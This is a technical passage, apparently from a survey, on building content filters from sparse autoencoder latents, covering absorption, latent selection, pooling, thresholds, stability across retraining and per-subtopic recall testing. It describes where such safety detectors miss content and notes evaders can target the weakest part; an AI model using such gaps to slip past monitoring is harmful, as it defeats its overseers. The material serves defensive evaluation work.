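The third row shows whether up to six numbers from the dictionary, chosen to detect a category such as weekdays, also reveal which weekday it is. The groups' advantage on word families is probably overstated, since the test treats a whole group of six as one unit but each ordinary latent as a separate unit. The first-letter comparison is fairer because it scores every number separately, but the advantage depends on sparsity. With 60 numbers active, the groups had 16% full absorption and BatchTopK had 15%. On the larger Mistral-7B, the groups had 4% full absorption and an ordinary SAE had 17%, though the ordinary SAE was twice as wide and had an L0 of 285 instead of 80.

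A detector that uses a group has better coverage than one that uses a single latent, but it is somewhat less precise. One group in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, so a filter for dates of birth that flagged any text activating this group would also flag "last summer". To avoid this, the developer would have to train a small classifier on the group's six numbers, which requires labels. The classifier's flags would also be harder to explain than those from a single latent with a clear meaning.

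Training an SAE again usually gives somewhat different latents, so a developer who retrains has to find the relevant ones again. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to carry the most useful latents from one run to the next. They start with a released Matryoshka dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and repeat the same cycle seven times:

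1. They score each latent in the smallest nested dictionary by how much it affects the model's prediction of the next token, multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the prediction error to its direction.
2. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. They train a new dictionary from scratch, except that the core latents keep their encoder directions, which stay fixed.

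The final core is the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. New dictionaries trained around it had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on *SAEBench*, but at the lowest L0 values their latents became much harder to describe in words. The core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents, which might have explained the improvement, but the results followed similar trends when the team applied the limit to all latents.

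The choice of core matters, since a random core of the same size had almost stopped firing by the end of training. But 197 latents chosen for their effect on ordinary predictions will mostly represent common, general concepts, and are unlikely to include one for a rare toxin. Finding the core also takes seven full training runs of 500 million tokens each. Even for a core latent, the method holds fixed only the direction the latent responds to. Training resets its firing threshold, so a developer would have to measure the detector's recall again after each run.

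### Good reconstruction without the right latents

All these designs assume that training at least roughly finds the model's features but misplaces some of their boundaries. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a case where this assumption fails. The artificial activations contained 256 known features in 64 dimensions. When the features were independent, about eight were present at once. In some settings, half of the features could appear only alongside a more general partner. A run counted as a full recovery if each feature had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

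None of the 200 training runs recovered all 256 features. Even in the best of the ten settings, only 3.6% of features had a matching latent on average. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but they did so by activating 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were features present. No latent met the study's definition of a merger of two features, and most pointed somewhere between many features.

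Doubling the training length barely changed the result in the width-256 setting with the best-aligned latents. A stronger L1 penalty improved the directions up to a point, after which they got worse and even more latents fired. Doubling the width to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, the largest gain from any change. Another 3,300 runs used a faster and more common training procedure and covered every combination of settings in the plan. None succeeded, though a third had only 128 latents and so could not have.

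The study used only plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and a single set of feature directions, so it provides little evidence about TopK or Matryoshka designs. Its features overlap heavily, and this may be closer to real models than the 50 orthogonal features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used. For developers, the warning sign is a dictionary that reconstructs very well but activates far more latents than expected.

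### Training on the text that matters

If a concept hardly appears in the training text, none of these designs gives it a latent, but changing the text can. The developer runs the language model over documents from the relevant field, records its activations at one layer, and uses them to train a new SAE or continue training an existing one. The language model stays the same.

Training on a specialist collection could greatly reduce the dictionary size needed to cover a field's rare concepts. For example, a compound might appear once in 100 million tokens of ordinary web text but once in 100,000 tokens of a chemistry collection. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary trained on the web text would need about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including one for the compound, while a dictionary trained on the collection would need only about 100,000. The rule comes from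 general text and may not hold exactly elsewhere, but the further training by Muhamed and colleagues, which gave an SAE latents for more of a field's rare terms, supports the basic idea.

Chat transcripts help for a similar reason. Many detectors process conversations, which contain direct requests to an assistant, refusals, and special markers that separate speakers. These rarely appear on web pages, so an SAE trained only on web pages may lack latents for them, even if the language model represents them clearly.

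An SAE trained on a single field may lack a latent for the field itself. If every document is about chemistry, the feature "about chemistry" is present on nearly every token and doesn't help distinguish one from another. In the one-latent experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that the decoder's fixed offset includes any feature without its own latent, in proportion to how often the feature appears. A feature that is almost always present could therefore end up almost entirely in the offset. The dictionary would make fine distinctions between compounds but might have no latent that separates chemistry from cooking. Its latents also would not have been trained to stay inactive on recipes, so a filter used on general traffic might raise many false alarms.

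Mixing in general text should reduce both problems, but it also makes the rare concepts rarer again. If one token in ten comes from the chemistry collection, the compound appears about once in a million tokens, which is still a hundred times as often as on the web. The developer should also choose L0 again for the new mixture, since the number of features present on a typical token may differ.

Training the dictionary on different text can't help if the language model doesn't represent the concept. It also doesn't remove the causes of absorption, and may make absorption more common. Once the dictionary has latents for dozens of individual nerve agents, each of them can fire in place of the latent for nerve agents in general. A developer who trains on a narrow field therefore has more reason than most to use a nested design.

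### The choices side by side

Some of the costs in the last column follow from how a design works and still need direct tests.

| Choice | Gap it reduces | Gap or cost it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | Missing rare concepts; hedging | Splitting, and often absorption |
| Lower L0 | Few gaps, but fewer false alarms | Missed cases of broad concepts; mixed latents |
| Higher L0 | Cases where a relevant latent just misses the cutoff | False alarms |
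| Matryoshka training | Splitting and absorption of general concepts, in most tests | Hedging in the inner dictionaries |
| Tree SAE | Cases where a parent is silent while its child fires | Cases where a parent's miss silences its children |
| Subspace-aware groups | Missed members of a family, such as one weekday | False alarms on related concepts |
| Distilled core | Absorption of common, general concepts | Latents that are hard to describe at low L0 |
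| Text from the target field | Missing concepts from that field | Missing general concepts; false alarms on other text |

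## Selecting latents and combining them

With a dictionary in hand, the developer still has to pick a few latents out of tens of thousands and turn their activations into one decision. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Collect passages that contain the concept, and harmless passages that resemble them in length, format and source. Hold some of each back for testing.
2. List candidate latents, using more than one kind of search.
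3. Choose how to pool each latent's activations over a passage, and how to combine the pooled values.
4. Set thresholds on a large sample of harmless text.
5. Keep the labelled passages, because a retrained dictionary needs a new search.

### What a forgotten latent costs

To see why the search matters, suppose 1,000 passages each contain one kind of personal data. A narrow dictionary has one broad latent for personal data, which detects 900 of the passages, spread evenly across the kinds. In a wider dictionary, that latent has split into four, none of which covers passport numbers.

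| Kind of data | Passages | Broad latent catches | Split latents catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 400 | 360 | 380 |
| Addresses | 250 | 225 | 240 |
| Phone numbers | 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Bank details | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Passport numbers | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 905 |

If a developer forgets to include the bank latent, the split set's recall is 81.0%. Including it raises recall to 90.5%, slightly above the broad latent's 90.0%. But the split set still detects no passport numbers, while the broad latent detects 90% of them. Anyone comparing only total recall would choose the split set despite this gap.

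The split set can also raise more false alarms. If each latent wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages, the broad latent flags 2,000 out of a million. The four split latents together flag between 2,000 and 8,000, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If the 1,000 passages are mixed into that million, about 31% of the broad latent's flags are correct, compared with as few as 10% of the split set's.

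### Finding candidates

There are four common ways to search, and each has its own blind spot.

| Search | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written labels | Nothing beyond the dictionary's labels | Absorbing latents, whose labels concern something else |
| Ranking on positive examples | Labelled passages | Latents for rare kinds, and for kinds absent from the examples |
| Directions near a known latent | One good latent | Absorbing latents, and distant pieces of the same concept |
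| Latents that fire together | A large sample of activations | Split latents, which rarely fire together |

The quickest way to find latents for a concept is to search their labels. Many public dictionaries label each latent with a short description, which a language model wrote after reading the texts where the latent fires most strongly. For an absorbing latent, those texts may have no visible connection to the concept. For example, a latent labelled "email signatures" might carry the phone-number direction for every number that appears in a signature, but a search for "phone" would not return it.

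A convincing label isn't strong evidence either. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if the feature is easy to describe in words. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Descriptions of the SAEs' latents could still score well on an automated test.

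Ranking avoids the labels altogether. The developer runs positive and harmless passages through the model and scores each latent by how differently it behaves on the two. A common score is the difference in mean activation,

$$d_i = \left|\,\overline{z_i}^{\,\text{positive}} - \overline{z_i}^{\,\text{harmless}}\,\right|$$

where *z*ᵢ is latent *i*'s pooled activation on a passage. Both Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, select latents this way. It can find an absorbing latent with an irrelevant label, as long as the positive passages include the cases that the latent has taken over.

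This score unduly favours latents that fire on many positives. In the invented example, suppose a latent counts as 1 on a passage where it fires and 0 elsewhere. The bank latent fires on 9.5% of the positives and 0.2% of the harmless passages, so it scores 0.093. A latent for business letters that fires on 30% of the positives and 15% of the harmless passages scores 0.15 and ranks higher, although it would be a very poor detector.

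*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much less uncertain a passage's label becomes once we know whether the latent fired. With equal numbers of positive and harmless passages, the bank latent scores 0.043 bits and the business-letter latent 0.024, which reverses their order. This score is probably better for a detector with few latents, because it ranks latents that are seldom wrong higher.

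Requiring a minimum firing rate can do more damage than ranking latents by a poor score. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model represents its assistant character and the personas it plays. At the tokens between turns, the study kept only latents that fired on at least 40% of samples, a cut-off set low to allow for splitting. That may suit a study of what a whole setting has in common. In the personal-data example, though, the most frequent of the four split latents, the one for names, fires on only 38% of positives, so the same cut-off would discard all four. Ranking latents within each kind of data solves this, because the bank latent fires on 95% of the passages with bank details. But the developer has to think of the kinds first, and won't find a passport latent by ranking if none of the passages has a passport number.

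Ranking also selects some latents that match accidental features of the sample instead of the concept. Danilov and colleagues checked for this by rewording their prompts and dropping latents that no longer fired often enough. As a second filter, Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight top-ranked latents for a task and another rank the descriptions by relevance. The top eight for detecting the phrase "living room" included a latent for objects used in scientific experiments.

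They measured the effect by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On text unlike the training data, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. They concluded that a third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, needed all eight latents. Pruning by label is therefore worth trying, but a latent with an odd label may represent part of the concept.

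Once the developer has one good latent, they can look for others whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to its own. This finds siblings such as the San Francisco latents, but it misses absorbing latents such as the one for "short", which contain only a little of the general direction. It can also miss latents that cover distant stretches of a curve, such as different decades. Some neighbours belong only partly to the concept. Leask and colleagues found latents in wider dictionaries that were close to several latents of a narrower one, probably because they combined them. No single similarity cut-off works across dictionaries, so it seems safer to take the nearest 50 or so latents and test each on labelled passages.

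The pieces of a split concept mostly don't fire together, so a search for latents that do will tend to miss them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish feature families, whose latents tend to fire on the same inputs, from split latents, which hardly overlap. A search that starts from the names latent could return latents for greetings and job titles but never reach the one for bank details. Searching for joint firing also returns latents that fire on many unrelated inputs. *Tree SAE* describes one that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no discernible meaning, yet many unrelated latents rarely fire without it.

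Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for latents that avoid each other as well as latents that fire together. They set *s*ᵢ to 1 if latent *i* fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't, then fit a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. In this model, what the other latents do on the token determines the odds that latent *i* fires:

$$\log\frac{P(s_i = 1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

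*h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires overall. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if *i* and *j* fire together more than their separate rates and their links to other latents would explain, and negative if they fire together less. Latents with strong links of either sign go into the same group. On a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the team hadn't looked for, covering measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

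Avoidance is also hard to detect between rare latents. If two independent latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they will fire together an average of 0.1 times in ten million tokens, so never seeing them together isn't evidence of avoidance. Looking only at positive passages helps. In the invented example, the names and address latents would coincide on about 91 of the 1,000 passages by chance, so an overlap of zero is evidence of avoidance. In real text, names and addresses often appear side by side, so the two latents may look more like a family.

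### Combining the latents

The simplest rule, which the Qwen Team used for toxic text, flags a passage if any chosen latent fires. In the example, the developer could run both dictionaries and add the broad latent to the four split ones. If their misses were independent, recall would rise to about 99% and recall on passport numbers would return to 90%, but there could be up to 10,000 false alarms per million messages.

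A weighted sum gives finer control. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a passage is positive as

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Several weak activations can add up to a flag, which helps with partial absorption, and a latent can have a negative weight. A latent for fiction, say, could offset the names latent on the names of characters.

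An L1 penalty on the weights keeps the list of latents short, but it tends to remove latents for rare kinds of content. Suppose that *z*ᵢ is 0 or 1, the training loss is an average over all passages, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' sizes. If a latent fires only on positives, and on a share *q* of all training passages, then it gets a weight of zero when

$$q\,(1 - p) \le \lambda$$

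Here *p* is the average probability that the classifier already gives those passages without the latent. Since 1 − *p* can't exceed 1, a latent with *q* below λ is always dropped, even if the classifier misses every case that the latent would catch. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 harmless passages, *q* is 0.19 for the names latent and 0.0475 for the bank latent. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore keep the names latent and drop the bank latent. Adding more passages of the rare kinds, or giving them more weight in training, raises *q* for the latents that detect them.

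The number of latents to allow is partly a choice between accuracy and readability. Across 113 classification datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with more latents. They settled on 16 for classifiers that a person could read and 128 for performance, and found that the dictionary's width mattered little. Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI used a dictionary of about 512,000 latents on a version of GPT-4o. Around 1,000 latents worked best, though the exact number made little difference, and for harassment ten were competitive when training data was plentiful. A classifier with 1,000 latents is less likely to miss part of the concept, but no reviewer will check that many weights.

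A shallow decision tree classifies an input by applying a short series of threshold tests to individual latents. In their work on classifiers for biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues found that trees of depth five did worse than logistic regression but were easier to interpret. Nearly all the thresholds were close to zero, so in practice the tests checked whether a latent had fired at all. A tree can also require two latents to fire together, which is useful for a concept that has no latent of its own but falls in the overlap between two broader latents.

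However, trees handle split concepts badly. A tree has to check every latent on the list, one after another, to clear a harmless passage under an any-latent rule. A tree of depth five can therefore apply that rule to at most five latents, too few to cover the eleven for San Francisco.

### Pooling over tokens

The developer must also choose how to reduce a latent's activations on hundreds of tokens to one value. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the activation at the last token, as is usual for probes. This works if the model has gathered the relevant information there. Tillman and Mossing found that, on movie reviews with little training data, using the last token beat taking each latent's maximum over the passage. For moderation, the maximum was clearly better.

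Taking the maximum of raw activations made the classifiers worse. A latent's maximum simply measures how strongly the latent fired at its strongest point, but a single raw activation takes part in many concepts, so its maximum could come from any of them.

Taking the maximum across tokens also means that a latent has to fire on only one relevant token to detect a passage. If it fired independently on each of ten relevant tokens with a probability of 30%, it would detect 97% of passages. But misses from splitting and absorption aren't independent. A latent that doesn't fire on one token of a passport number probably won't fire on the rest of it, or on the next passport number.

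Averaging over tokens is another option, and *AbsTopK* (2025) found it slightly better than the maximum on 35 tasks such as recognising a text's topic, language or sentiment. These are mostly properties of a whole text, and the texts were at most 128 tokens long. But if a phone number takes up ten tokens of a 1,000-token message, averaging shrinks its latent's activation a hundredfold. The maximum therefore seems safer for restricted content that may be brief.

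Taking each latent's maximum activation across a prompt's tokens can lead to overfitting. Bricken and colleagues note that this gives a classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as using only the last token. The maximum did better on their synthetic test prompts, but the last token did better on prompts written by people. They suspect that the extra latents let the classifier learn quirks of the synthetic training data. The developer should therefore compare pooling methods on real messages.

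They also suggest learned attention, where the classifier learns which tokens to look at. One simple version scores each token by multiplying its activation *a*ₜ by a learned vector *q*, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot a_t}}{\sum_u e^{\,q\cdot a_u}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_t \alpha_t\, z_{i,t}$$

If nearly all the weight falls on the phone number, the result is close to the maximum, and if the weights are equal, it is the average. The vector *q* needs labelled data and adds a part to the detector that a reviewer can't read. Attention pooling also helps probes on raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests the apparent advantage of pooled latents shrank once these probes used attention pooling too. The survey also warns that studies of latent classifiers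 differ in selection and classifier as well as pooling, so their disagreements shouldn't be attributed to pooling alone.

### Setting the thresholds

In a TopK dictionary, whether a latent fires depends on how strongly all the others respond to the same token. Tillman and Mossing removed this dependence after training by replacing the TopK rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, chosen so that an average of 64 still fired per token. A detector then needs to compute only the latents it uses. They also tried giving the classifier the scores from before any cutoff, which made no substantial difference.

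A threshold just above zero lets in weak, meaningless activations, like those of the time-of-day latent on political words. A high threshold misses cases of partial absorption. Latents differ in both respects, so each should have its own threshold. A practical way to set the thresholds is to start from the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle. If the four split latents' errors don't overlap, staying within the broad latent's 2,000 false alarms per million allows them an average of 500 per million each. The bank latent can have a larger share if missing bank details is worse than missing a name.

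Rates this low take a lot of text to measure. A latent that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 200,000 messages, which would produce about 100 false alarms. If the messages come from ordinary traffic, a person only has to check the ones the latent flags. The final measurement should use all the latents together, since their errors may overlap.

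### Why the set doesn't survive retraining

A detector's list of latents gives their positions in one dictionary. If the dictionary is retrained, the latent at the same position may represent something unrelated. A developer can try to match the old latents to new ones by comparing their directions, but many have no counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. 42% of latents were shared for a dictionary of about 32,000 on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for one of about 131,000 on Llama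 3 8B. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

If each of four chosen latents had an independent 30% chance of reappearing in another SAE, all four would reappear less than 1% of the time. That estimate is too low if detectors mostly use common, clear latents, which seem to be more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

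The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and they responded more to the form of text than to its meaning. Descriptions of 39% of them mentioned parts of words, compared with 11% for stable latents. Latents for bank or passport numbers, which are rare strings in a fixed format, could therefore be less reliable across runs than latents for broad topics.

As a group, the unstable latents still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided the region differently. Bhalla and colleagues expect this when a concept forms a curve, since a curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. One run might have a latent for the years 1970 to 1979 and the next a latent for 1975 to 1984. A date-of-birth filter that carried over only the closest match would then have a new gap from 1970 to 1974.

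The dictionary's settings strongly affect how stable its latents are. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, plain ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had up to 81% stable latents, though they explained less of the variance in the activations than TopK ones (83% against 89%). Among TopK dictionaries, allowing more active latents lowered stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70m, a very small model. With 64 active latents, 64% of the dictionary reappeared in both of two other runs; with 128 it was 56%, and with 256 only 3%. Most latents in that last dictionary hardly ever fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. A high L0 may help recall, as the first-letter tests suggested, but also make the detector harder to carry over to another dictionary.

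Longer training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A developer may be able to tell which latents are at risk without training a second dictionary. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how closely a latent's ten nearest neighbours point in its direction. Unexpectedly, latents in crowded regions were more stable. These tests used models of at most about 400 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

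A developer who loses the old latents can still have a working detector, but has to search the new dictionary for replacements. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet when the team chose the best single latent for each concept afresh, accuracy stayed close to the reference's, so the new dictionary usually had a latent about as good as the old one.

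Matching latents by direction can shorten that search when only the random start has changed. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of stable latents and their closest matches had a median correlation of 0.90 on the same text. A close match is therefore a good candidate, though it may not have the same recall. It is a much weaker candidate when the width changes, as the latent for words beginning with "a" showed.

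Even with the same dictionary, some of a concept's latents can also stop firing when the surrounding words change. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) added up to five adjectives to nouns in a fixed sentence, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel", for example, and checked which latents still fired on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, and more stopped with each added adjective.

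Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce absorption by more specific latents, showed broadly the same pattern, so absorption may not explain the loss. Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of those scored near zero on the noun instead of being strongly suppressed. In a TopK dictionary, some loss is unavoidable, since each new latent that fires takes the place of another.

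The figures count every latent active on the noun, so they don't measure how often the one or two latents a detector relies on would stop firing. They are still a reason to collect each kind of positive passage in several wordings, both for choosing latents and for testing them. If every example of bank details contains "my account number is", the developer can't tell whether the chosen latent will also fire on "the old joint savings account we closed in March".

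## Measuring coverage and tracing each gap to its cause

A single recall figure is a poor basis for approving a filter, as the missed passport numbers in the personal-data example showed. Someone judging a filter needs to know the recall for each part of the concept and the cause of any low recall, since a repair that works for one cause can be useless for another.

### Dividing the concept before looking at the latents

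Testers should take the list of parts from the policy or law behind the filter, and write it before they look at the dictionary. Someone who has already seen latents for names, addresses and phone numbers will tend to divide personal data the same way, and the test will then contain only what the detector covers. A list based on a data-protection law would include passport numbers even if no latent responded to them.

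The list should cover languages and formats as well as subtopics, because latents can respond to the form of a text as well as its meaning, as the separate latents for capital and lowercase L do. It should include messages that mix two languages, and formats such as ordinary sentences, tables, computer code, and numbers with spaces between the digits.

Each test passage should, if possible, contain only one subtopic. If a letter contains both a name and a passport number, a detector can flag it for the name alone, and the letter will still count as a success for passport numbers.

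Five subtopics, six languages and eight formats make 240 combinations, and 300 examples of each would take 72,000 passages. But 2,400 passages, spread evenly across the combinations, give each format 300 examples, each language 400 and each subtopic 480, because every passage counts once under each heading. Each combination then has ten examples, which is too few to measure its recall. Still, if the filter misses all ten phone numbers in Arabic tables, the testers have almost certainly found a gap. They wouldn't notice it from the overall recall for phone numbers, which would fall by only about two percentage points.

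The report on a filter should give the recall for every part, along with the lowest of these figures:

$$R_{worst} = \min_g \frac{\text{cases flagged in part } g}{\text{cases in part } g}$$

Average recall depends on how many examples of each part of the concept the testers collected. Recall on the worst part is unaffected by these counts and is closer to what an evader cares about, since they can choose which part to use. It still needs to be reported with the false positive rate, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall on every part.

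The harmless text used to measure that rate should come in its natural proportions, because a balanced sample can make a description or a detector look much more precise than it is. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule describing which tokens activate the main latent for the letter B. The rule had an F1 of 0.93 on a sample with fixed numbers of tokens from each group, but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary.

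### How many examples each part needs

If a filter misses a share *m* of a part's cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent examples is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 50 cases, the true miss rate could therefore still be almost 6%. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. Even a few misses raise the limit considerably:

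| Examples | No misses | One miss | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

These limits assume that the examples are independent, and passages from a template are not. Suppose a developer fills each of 30 templates with ten different phone numbers. If passages from the same template have a correlation of 0.5 in whether the filter misses them, the 300 passages carry about as much information as

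$$\frac{300}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 55$$

independent ones. With no misses, the limit is then about 5%, not 1%. Varying the wording is worth more than varying the numbers.

When testers measure many parts, the worst result is partly bad luck. If a filter has a true recall of 90% on each of 20 parts and the testers use 50 examples per part, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 82%. They should retest the weakest parts on new examples before looking for a cause. A small sample can also miss a real gap. To be 95% confident that all 20 parts have miss rates below 1%, the testers need about 600 examples of each part with no misses.

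For rare content, 600 examples may not exist. The report should then give the upper limit on the miss rate that the available examples support. With 20 examples and no misses, that limit is 14%.

### Testing on subtopics that the detector has never seen

No list of subtopics is complete, so testers also need to estimate how well the detector catches material from subtopics nobody listed. They can leave one subtopic out of every step that uses labels, including choosing the latents, fitting their weights and setting the thresholds, then measure recall on that subtopic and repeat for each of the others. A random split of the passages doesn't test this, because every subtopic appears in both the training and test sets. If recall is 95% with a random split but 60% on held-out subtopics, the detector works mostly on subtopics that were included when it was built.

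Zhang and colleagues went further and left a concept out of the SAE's training data. They used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and trained SAEs on activations from the image model DINOv3. Each detector used up to 20 latents and flagged an image only if all of them fired.

The removed class was the tench, a freshwater fish. With tench photographs in the training data, a single latent in a TopK dictionary detected them with an F1 of 0.98. Without them, the best combination of latents had an F1 of 0.80. For plain ReLU dictionaries, the F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). A reviewer checking that detector's flags would have found few errors, although it missed 39% of the tench. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed, so a total over all ten would have hidden much of the loss.

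A detector could easily do worse on a new subtopic. The team chose the latents using labelled tench photographs, which a developer can't do for a subtopic nobody has thought of. The tench is also the class that a linear classifier separates most easily from the others. However, requiring every latent to fire lowers recall. Flagging an image when any of several latents fired might have caught more tench, with more false alarms.

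The same study compared latents with a supervised linear classifier on the raw activations. On Imagenette, the classifier had an F1 of about 0.998, while the best latent combinations had 0.897 for TopK dictionaries and 0.752 for ReLU ones. The team points out that the comparison is uneven because their supervision differed. The classifier fitted a weight to every number in the activation and was scored on the images it trained on, while the latent detectors used labels only to choose latents. The result is good evidence that the activations contained information these combinations didn't capture, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be on new images.

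### Finding the cause of a weak part

Low recall alone gives little indication of its cause. Across the 36 dictionaries in their first-letter tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the absorption rate correlated at only 0.15 with the share of cases that a letter's latent missed, but at 0.95 with the share that it missed and another latent took up. Diagnosing a gap therefore requires examining what else happens on the missed cases.

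The developer should first read some of those cases, to rule out wrong labels, and look at the chosen latents' activations before any threshold. If the latents fire weakly, or if averaging over a long text has diluted them, the threshold or the pooling is at fault. Otherwise:

1. Train a linear probe on raw activations, using examples of the weak part and similar harmless text, and test it on new examples. If it fails, the information may not be linearly readable at that layer.
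2. If it succeeds, train the same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstructions. If this one fails, the dictionary has dropped the information.
3. If both succeed, look for latents outside the detector that fire on most of the missed cases but seldom on the harmless text. If one stands out, suspect splitting or absorption.
4. If none stands out, the information is probably spread over many latents, and the concept has no latent of its own.

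Probing the model's raw activations keeps a developer from blaming the dictionary for something the model doesn't represent well. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a model trained on chess games, in which linear probes had an F1 below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts. The dictionaries also did worst on those six.

A probe can fail even when the information is present. With 30 examples and 2,000 numbers per activation, there may be too little data, in which case the probe's score will keep rising as the developer adds examples. The information may also be at another layer or token, or separating it may take more than one boundary. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data in which other concepts surrounded one concept. A single ReLU latent, which draws one flat boundary like a linear probe, detected it with an F1 of 0.405. Requiring seven latents to fire at once raised this to 0.887.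 They prove that enough latents used this way can separate a concept if and only if the smallest convex region around its examples contains no other examples. A small nonlinear classifier is therefore worth trying before giving up on the layer.

A probe can also score well by relying on clues that have little to do with the concept. In the chess study, probes on a model with random weights still reached 0.89 on whether a player could castle. Castling rights depend partly on how far the game has gone, which a probe can pick up from the text. For a filter, a simple control is to train a classifier on word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the test examples probably share too much vocabulary.

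Google DeepMind's researchers have compared probes on the original activations with probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, using harmful requests. The developer should train a new probe on the reconstructions instead of reusing the old one, because reconstruction can shrink or tilt a direction without losing the information in it.

The raw-activation probe can also show where its evidence comes from on each missed case. Let *w* be the probe's weights and *d*ⱼ the decoder direction of latent *j*. Since an activation is the sum of the firing latents' contributions, a fixed offset and the SAE residual, the probe's score divides in the same way:

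$$w \cdot a = \sum_j f_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot b_{dec} + w \cdot (a - a')$$

The invented scores below leave out the fixed offset, and each row adds up to 4.0:

| Missed case | Chosen latents | Largest other latent | Remaining latents | Residual | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Splitting or absorption |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 | No dedicated latent |
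| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | Dropped by the dictionary |

Real cases will be messier, and negative contributions can cancel positive ones, so it is best to average over all the missed cases in a part and look for a consistent pattern.

**Splitting or absorption.** In both cases another latent supplies the missing direction. That latent is mainly about the concept in splitting, but mainly about something else in absorption. A latent that covers a split-off part of the concept points strongly along the probe's direction. In the first-letter tests, Chanin and colleagues found that one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out for each letter by this measure. Squaring a latent's cosine similarity with the probe gives the share of its squared length that lies along the probe's direction. This share is only 1.4% for the absorbing "short" latent, compared with roughly 36% for the main S latent.

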